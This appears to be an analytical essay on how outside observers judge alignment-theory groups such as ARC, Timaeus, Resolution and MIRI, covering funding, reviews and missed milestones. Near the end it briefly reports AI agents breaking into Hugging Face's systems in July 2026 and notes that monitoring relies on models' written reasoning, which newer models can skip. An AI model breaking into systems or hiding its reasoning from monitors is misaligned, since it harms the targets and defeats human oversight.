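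**Research areas can fill each other's gaps.** Resolution wants to work on scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they can't check unaided. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. A theorist might prove that honest arguments win when both sides play the best possible strategy. That proof is no use if training never reaches those strategies, and learning theory might show whether it can. The founders also hope that singular learning theory will show when in training to intervene, and that scalable oversight will show what behaviour to aim for. Separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months would do so six times in three years.

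Security is partly a fixed cost. AI developers may be unwilling, or in some cases not allowed, to give outsiders their newest models without strong protection against theft. Suppose an organisation needs four security engineers at $400,000 a year each. The total of $1.6 million would be nearly two-thirds of Timaeus's funding for 2025, but only 5% of the staff budget of an 80-person organisation.

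The founders expect to raise money more easily together than as separate small groups. The speed and size of Coefficient Giving's grant support this.

The founders chose not to join an AI company, although joining one would have given them better access to models and computing power. They think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They also want to be free to speak out if they find only evidence that alignment is hard.

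Timaeus's history gives some support for the argument about scale. In early 2025 it hoped to show concrete safety improvements on leading models within 6 to 12 months, and to apply its tools to models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. The reward-model study came out much later than that and relied on calculations for a smaller model. A lack of staff and engineering may have slowed the work, but the methods may also be harder to apply than Timaeus expected, and more money would help much less with that problem.

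### The case for small teams

Small groups have produced most of the results that Resolution is building on. Three people wrote the ELK report, six wrote the paper on random networks, and three wrote the reward-model study. The calculations cost between a few dollars and a few thousand, so more computing power would probably not have changed the results much. The main difficulties were conceptual, such as ARC's lack of a method for trained networks and the unproven link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. More researchers could speed up work on these problems by trying more ideas at once, but it is less clear that an organisation of 80 would solve them faster than several independent groups.

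The founders say that small teams benefit from focus, strong leadership, a distinct culture and little time spent on coordination. To keep these advantages, they plan to give a handful of research directors, all reporting to Irving, wide freedom over hiring, culture and the direction of their work. Coordination still gets harder with size, because the number of possible pairs of colleagues grows from 28 in a team of 8 to 3,160 in a team of 80. If the divisions work separately enough to avoid this problem, they may also lose some of the exchange of ideas that justified combining them.

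Ideas have also spread between separate organisations. Scott Aaronson, an academic computer scientist, worked with Dunbar on a version of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. Resolution's founders cite their earlier collaboration between AISI and Timaeus, which took place while the two were separate, as a reason to merge. The founders would answer that such exchanges are too slow when the time left may be short.

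Security concerns don't necessarily prevent a small nonprofit from getting early access to leading models either. In 2023 ARC's evaluations team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. ARC spent $80,000 on outside cybersecurity services that year, not counting any work by its own staff. A company might now ask for much more protection, especially for models that could help with cyberattacks.

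The founders say they aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not deliberately working against them. Language models still make mistakes, and the hardest to catch come from poor judgement about which questions to pursue or which definitions to use. If such a mistake spread through shared tools, it could affect every team in a large organisation at once, but the founders hope that when one team notices a problem, the others will hear about it quickly. ARC is trying a cheaper approach, with one automation lead and a small group of researchers. If this works well, it will weaken the claim that automating theoretical research needs an organisation of Resolution's size.

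#### Competition for researchers

The firm part of Resolution's grant could instead have funded 14 groups for three years, each with an annual budget equal to Timaeus's in 2025. The obstacle is finding people to lead them. Resolution's founders say there is a shortage of experienced researchers who could help start new organisations, and admit they may make it worse by recruiting the same people.

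ARC is one of the organisations that could lose out to Resolution, since both are hiring and Resolution's list of possible research areas includes heuristic arguments and the estimation of rare failures. AISI has already lost its chief scientist and several members of the team that ran the Alignment Project, which funds ARC. Those who moved to Resolution can still do alignment research there, but AISI, a public funder, now has fewer experts to judge which projects to support.

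Resolution has proposed several ways to limit the damage. It plans to publish most of its work quickly and openly, unless the work could be misused. It also hopes to share its automation tools with other groups, though the security needed for access to the newest models may prevent this. Its founders say they will urge donors to support smaller organisations too. The small grants that Resolution makes from its own budget could help, but they would make some independent groups dependent on a larger organisation that competes with them for staff.

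The founders don't currently plan to hire or train researchers who need much mentoring. They worry that this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers, and suggest that the field create positions like postdocs, where younger people could pursue their own ideas. Resolution has no such programme yet, so for now new approaches to alignment theory will still have to start much as Timaeus did, with a few people and a small grant.

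## How outside observers judge the work

ARC and Timaeus are hard to judge because the benefit they hope for is years away and few outsiders know the mathematics well. Even a final failure would reveal little about whether a group deserved its funding. Suppose a strong group has a 10% chance of reaching its main goal, roughly what Christiano gives ARC, and a weak group has a 1% chance. A funder who starts out thinking a group is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then sees it fail, should put the chance that it was strong at:

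(0.5 · 0.90) / (0.5 · 0.90 + 0.5 · 0.99) ≈ 48%

A funder can learn more from smaller milestones. If a strong group would meet a milestone 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, a miss lowers the estimated chance that the group is strong from 50% to 20%. This only works if the group states the milestone in advance and an outsider can tell whether it was met.

### The MIRI precedent

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, began full-time mathematical research on AI safety in 2013, eight years before ARC existed. Its "Agent Foundations" agenda was about how an ideal reasoner should think and decide, rather than about neural networks. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which later funded both ARC and Timaeus, organised an unusually thorough outside review of this work before deciding on a grant.

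MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too much computation to settle. For example, someone who can't calculate a distant digit of π should give each possible digit a probability of 10%. The fifth paper was about programs that reason reliably about programs like themselves.

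Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were the outside reviewers. The fifth result was still confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the foundation, spent about 100 hours on the agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their views. Christiano had worked with MIRI, and the foundation asked for papers by newer staff partly to avoid reviewing anything he had co-written.

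The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered.

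#### Good mathematics, doubtful relevance

The paper about self-reasoning programs got the best technical marks. A computer can check proofs about another program that checks proofs, but Gödel's theorems prevent a system from proving its own consistency, which makes it hard for a program to verify a successor that reasons the same way. The paper showed how to do this for any chosen number of layers. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called the result an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately.

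Both advisers who reviewed the same paper doubted that the problem would matter for real AI systems, which they expected to reason by rules of thumb instead of by proving theorems. One rated the work about as promising as other safety research, and the other rated it lower.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied to the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He traced most of the disagreement to two of his beliefs, which nobody can check by reading a technical paper: that it would be very hard to align AI smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first.

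MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would need much longer discussions to see the point. If so, an unfavourable review is weak evidence against a theory group, though a group that had achieved nothing could make the same argument.

#### What happened next

The confidential result was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims by treating the probabilities as share prices on a market. The prices must be set so that no efficient trader who risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. A machine learning researcher whom the foundation's advisers rated highly gave this work a very positive review. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy raised the funding to $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times the previous annual amount (*Machine Intelligence Research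 Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). Most of its advisers' arguments still left the foundation sceptical.

MIRI then turned to a new set of projects and kept most of the work secret, so outsiders had little to judge. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main project, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". He couldn't say whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year, and Open Philanthropy had awarded it $4.38 million.

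By January 2024, MIRI had made policy and communications its main focus (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time and now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In a discussion of MIRI (2025) and its fundraising, a MIRI employee gave the personal view that the Agent Foundations work was a "slam dunk" for its time, but that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

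Ten years after the review, the leading AI systems are neural networks, so the advisers' main doubt about relevance looks sound so far. That objection applies less to ARC and Timaeus because they study neural networks. ARC has also given outsiders more to measure than MIRI did, since anyone can compare its algorithms with random sampling. Both groups still depend, as MIRI did, on the few outsiders who can follow the work.

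### Funders and surveys

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has funded ARC, Timaeus and Resolution, but it doesn't appear to have published a technical review of any of them like the one it organised for MIRI. In 2016 it consulted 12 reviewers before granting MIRI $500,000, while it decided on the far larger grant to Resolution in six weeks. It may have done a lot of private checking, and it had known most of the people for years. Knowing them is useful to a funder, but it makes the grants less independent as judgements of the work. Holden Karnofsky was helping to lead the foundation and sat on ARC's board when it funded ARC in 2022.

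The UK AI Security Institute's support for ARC is similarly limited as an outside judgment. Geoffrey Irving was the institute's chief scientist when it funded the work, and he now leads Resolution. Charity databases don't help, because the tax returns they publish cover income, spending and pay, not research quality.

Annual surveys of the field mainly catalogue projects. Shallow Review's entry on ARC's agenda, which runs through 2025, estimates that one to ten full-time staff work on it and lists four outputs, but does not assess the quality of the work. The critiques field is empty, although one of the four outputs is David Matolcsi's critical account of the agenda. The entry also describes the methods ARC hopes to find as understandable to humans, which ARC does not require.

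### Academic referees

Several of Timaeus's papers have passed peer review. In early 2025 Timaeus reported that its paper on attention heads was a spotlight at ICLR, a distinction above ordinary acceptance, and that its paper on developmental stages had won a best-paper award at a 2024 workshop. ARC has presented parts of its programme, including the matching sampling principle, as blog posts, which aren't peer-reviewed.

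Referees judge whether a paper is new, sound and clear, but they rarely have to decide whether its result would make a dangerous AI system safer. The MIRI reviews show that these two judgements can differ widely. The paper on self-reasoning programs had already appeared at a conference when the foundation's advisers doubted its relevance.

Referees also miss errors. In 2019 *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a theorem by Andrew Critch about cooperation between programs, which Soares had listed in 2016 among MIRI's most interesting findings. According to Levine, an AI model found a gap in the proof in July 2026 while checking a list of open problems. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and other researchers have since proved a version of it in a form that a computer can check.

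### Mathematicians

Lionel Levine's guide for mathematicians, dated September 2026, gives the fullest recent assessment of singular learning theory from outside Timaeus. Levine credits the theory with a precise account of why a Bayesian learner generalises, but considers it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solution gradient descent finds. He describes the evidence for developmental interpretability as preliminary and mostly from fairly small networks, though he notes that related methods have picked out tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model with a billion weights. He adds that the theory does not imply that the solution a learner prefers will be the behaviour its developers intended.

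Two of his open problems identify gaps in Timaeus's approach:

- **Whether simple means understandable.** A small network can learn to add numbers modulo p by using one wave frequency in each working neuron, an algorithm that people can read from the weights. Levine asks whether every exact solution with the lowest local learning coefficient (LLC) has this form. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons. A counterexample would mean that a solution can be simple by Timaeus's measure without being easy to understand.
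- **What to measure between stages.** Some networks pause during training at saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The LLC measures how fast the volume of low-loss settings shrinks, but near a saddle that volume doesn't shrink to zero, because there are always settings with a lower loss nearby. Levine asks for a definition that works there.

He has some ties to the field. He thanks Jesse Hoogland, who helped lead Timaeus and later helped found Resolution, for conversations, and he wants to recruit mathematicians. He wrote the first draft with an AI model, which summarised about 100 papers for him, and then edited the draft extensively.

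Levine names ARC only in a list of institutes. This is weak evidence about ARC's quality, because he organised the guide around fields of mathematics and selected a few topics from each. But he presents logical induction, the result that changed Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI, as one answer to how AI agents could reason about each other. He also devotes several pages to a theorem on cooperating programs from a 2014 paper that Christiano co-wrote with MIRI researchers and others. A count of that work's uses in 2016 would have included neither discussion.

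*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), a survey from within the field of singular learning theory, is more favorable to the theory but includes two warnings. Many settings of the weights can do the same job, so nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a network has learned what its designer intended. Even a huge dataset is also far from the infinite one the theorems assume. The LLC doesn't solve the first problem, because two settings that make identical predictions can have different coefficients, and neither coefficient shows whether the network has learned what its designer intended.

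### Researchers at AI companies

Researchers at AI companies have said little in public about either programme. Amodei and Olah were among the four advisers who assessed MIRI, but Open Philanthropy published the reviews anonymously, and one adviser didn't allow publication. No leading company appears to have published an assessment of ARC's estimators or Timaeus's measurements. Timaeus has presented its work at several of the companies, and Christiano can raise ideas at OpenAI as a board member, but neither shows what the companies' researchers think.

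### Visitors and forum critics

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a physicist's account of two weeks with ARC in December 2025. He had expected the work to be unusually abstract but found the problems "astonishingly concrete". Most of the daily work was arguing at a whiteboard about difficult combinatorics. He compared ARC to an academic computer science lab, with projects, regular meetings, papers and talks. He liked that the agenda had a clear story of how it could help with AI far more capable than people, and that researchers could test parts of it on toy problems.

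He compared estimating rare failures to building a bridge. An engineer works out from a bridge's structure how likely it is to fail in heat, wind or heavy traffic, rather than waiting to see how often it falls down. The comparison explains ARC's aim well but leaves out the hard part, since engineers choose a bridge's parts and know what each one does. His account is friendly to ARC. Mike Winer, who works with ARC, had invited him, the group gave him problems suited to his training, and he ends by encouraging readers to apply for a job at ARC. He had also stopped following the field closely after 2022.

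The harshest detailed judgements have come from forum posts. Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, put the chance that its ambitious plan would succeed at about zero, and Joar Skalse argued that singular learning theory had not explained why networks generalise. In late 2024, a commenter with a background in mathematics objected that ARC had built its whole plan on one idea about independence without showing that it was the right foundation. He wanted ARC to start from real networks and asked, for example, what independence assumption would account for the random texture of a cat's fur in an image model, but ARC had no answer.

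The ARC researcher who replied called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read. He admitted that ARC had focused too much on its most specific ideas, and said its research was already becoming less tied to them. The matching sampling principle, which ARC adopted the following year, is consistent with that shift because it lets an estimator use any mechanistic method that is accurate enough. Forum critics have no formal standing, and some have a history with the group they criticise, but they have examined more closely than referees usually do whether the plans would make AI safer.

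### A comparison with Simplex

Simplex, a small research organisation started by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, applies computational mechanics to neural networks. This theory from physics describes how best to predict a sequence whose source has hidden states. A good predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after every symbol. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps flipping it. The first coin lands heads 80% of the time and the second 20%. After one head, the probability that it is the first coin is 80%, and after two it is 94%. With three hidden states, every possible set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for some sources the points that a predictor can reach form a fractal. In 2024 Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from such a source and found that a linear map turned its activations into the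 predicted fractal.

An outsider can easily judge the result from Shai and colleagues, because the theory predicts the shape before anyone looks inside the network. Timaeus's early study of training stages was harder to judge, since the researchers first found the stages and then searched for changes that matched them. But Shai and colleagues knew the hidden states because they made the training data themselves, and nobody knows the full set of hidden states for human language. A network could also track the world accurately and still pursue the wrong goal, so the benefit for safety is about as distant as it is for ARC's work.

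### Citations and use by other groups

Citation counts are a poor measure here, because researchers also cite work they doubt. The UCLA researchers and a group that studied tiny networks with known answers, both outside Timaeus, used its software, but their results are mostly evidence against the sampler. More favourable uses include Cullen and colleagues' study of grokking and several theorists' work on exact values and bounds.

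ARC's most widely used contribution is still its first problem, eliciting latent knowledge. Several groups have run experiments on it or on anomaly detection. Few people have taken up ARC's later mathematics apart from Dunbar and Aaronson and the entrants to ARC's contest. The entrants were competing for prize money, so their interest is weaker evidence that others find the mathematics useful.

### Adoption by AI companies

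Neither group can point to a leading company that trains or monitors its models differently because of the group's theory. Companies don't publish everything they do, so some may use the theory without saying so. Levine notes, however, that current safety practice depends heavily on reading the text a model writes while it reasons. Researchers investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents broke into the company's systems, relied on such transcripts.

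This could change. Levine also points out that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. If that continues, companies will have a stronger reason to want the kind of tools ARC and Timaeus are trying to build, which work from a network's internal calculations, though this wouldn't make their present tools any more reliable.

### Promises and results

Both groups have stated goals with dates or rough timeframes. The table compares these goals with what each group had achieved two years later, or by October 2026 if two years haven't passed.

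| Stated | Goal | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, April 2021 | A good chance that theory brings big improvements in alignment within a few years, and that leading labs use them | No method in use by 2023, or apparently by 2026 | No |
| ARC, December 2021 | By the end of 2022, be well on the way to solving ELK, or know clearly why it is hard | Neither a solution nor a proof that it is impossible | No |
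| ARC, November 2022 | Use heuristic arguments to estimate rare failures | Beat ordinary sampling on small language models in 2024, but lost to a search for bad inputs | Partly |
| ARC, November 2022 | Use them to tell why a model makes a prediction | No working method | No |
| Timaeus, early 2024 | Analyse GPT-2 by the end of the year | Reported LLC estimates for models with billions of weights by early 2025 | Mostly |
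| Timaeus, early 2024 | Know by mid-year whether automated circuit discovery is feasible | In early 2025, still expected new techniques later that year; by 2026, could sort text by how a network responds to it | Late, in part |
| Timaeus, early 2025 | Publish follow-up work on susceptibilities | Published that year | Yes |
| Timaeus, early 2025 | Finish two projects with the UK AI Security Institute by April | No published results apparent | Unclear |
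| Timaeus, early 2025 | Apply its tools to models with tens of billions of weights during 2025 | Calculated weights for training data on a 9-billion-weight model and reused them on a 27-billion-weight one in 2026 | Late, in part |
| Timaeus, early 2025 | Show safety improvements on leading models within 6 to 12 months | Improved a reward model in September 2026, on a model far from the frontier | No |

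Some of these verdicts are debatable. Timaeus wanted to analyse GPT-2 with its developmental tools, and it soon worked with larger models. But estimating one number for a network achieves much less than explaining how the network works, and the UCLA results put some of the estimates in doubt. Whether Timaeus met its goal for models with tens of billions of weights depends on whether reusing the weights from a smaller model counts.

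Timaeus met more of its goals than ARC did, partly because many of Timaeus's goals involved scaling up a method it already had, while ARC's involved solving problems that nobody knew how to solve. Both organizations did worst on the goals closest to safety. Timaeus's papers and larger models arrived roughly when it expected, but its improvement to a reward model came late and on a much weaker system than it had hoped.

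ARC was more open than Timaeus about its chances of success. Christiano had put the probability of major progress on ELK within a year at 25%, and he and his colleagues warned in 2022 that neither use of heuristic arguments was straightforward. Missing a target is weak evidence against a group that expected to miss it. Timaeus attached no probabilities to the goals in its progress posts, so nobody can tell whether its late results were due to bad luck or overconfidence.
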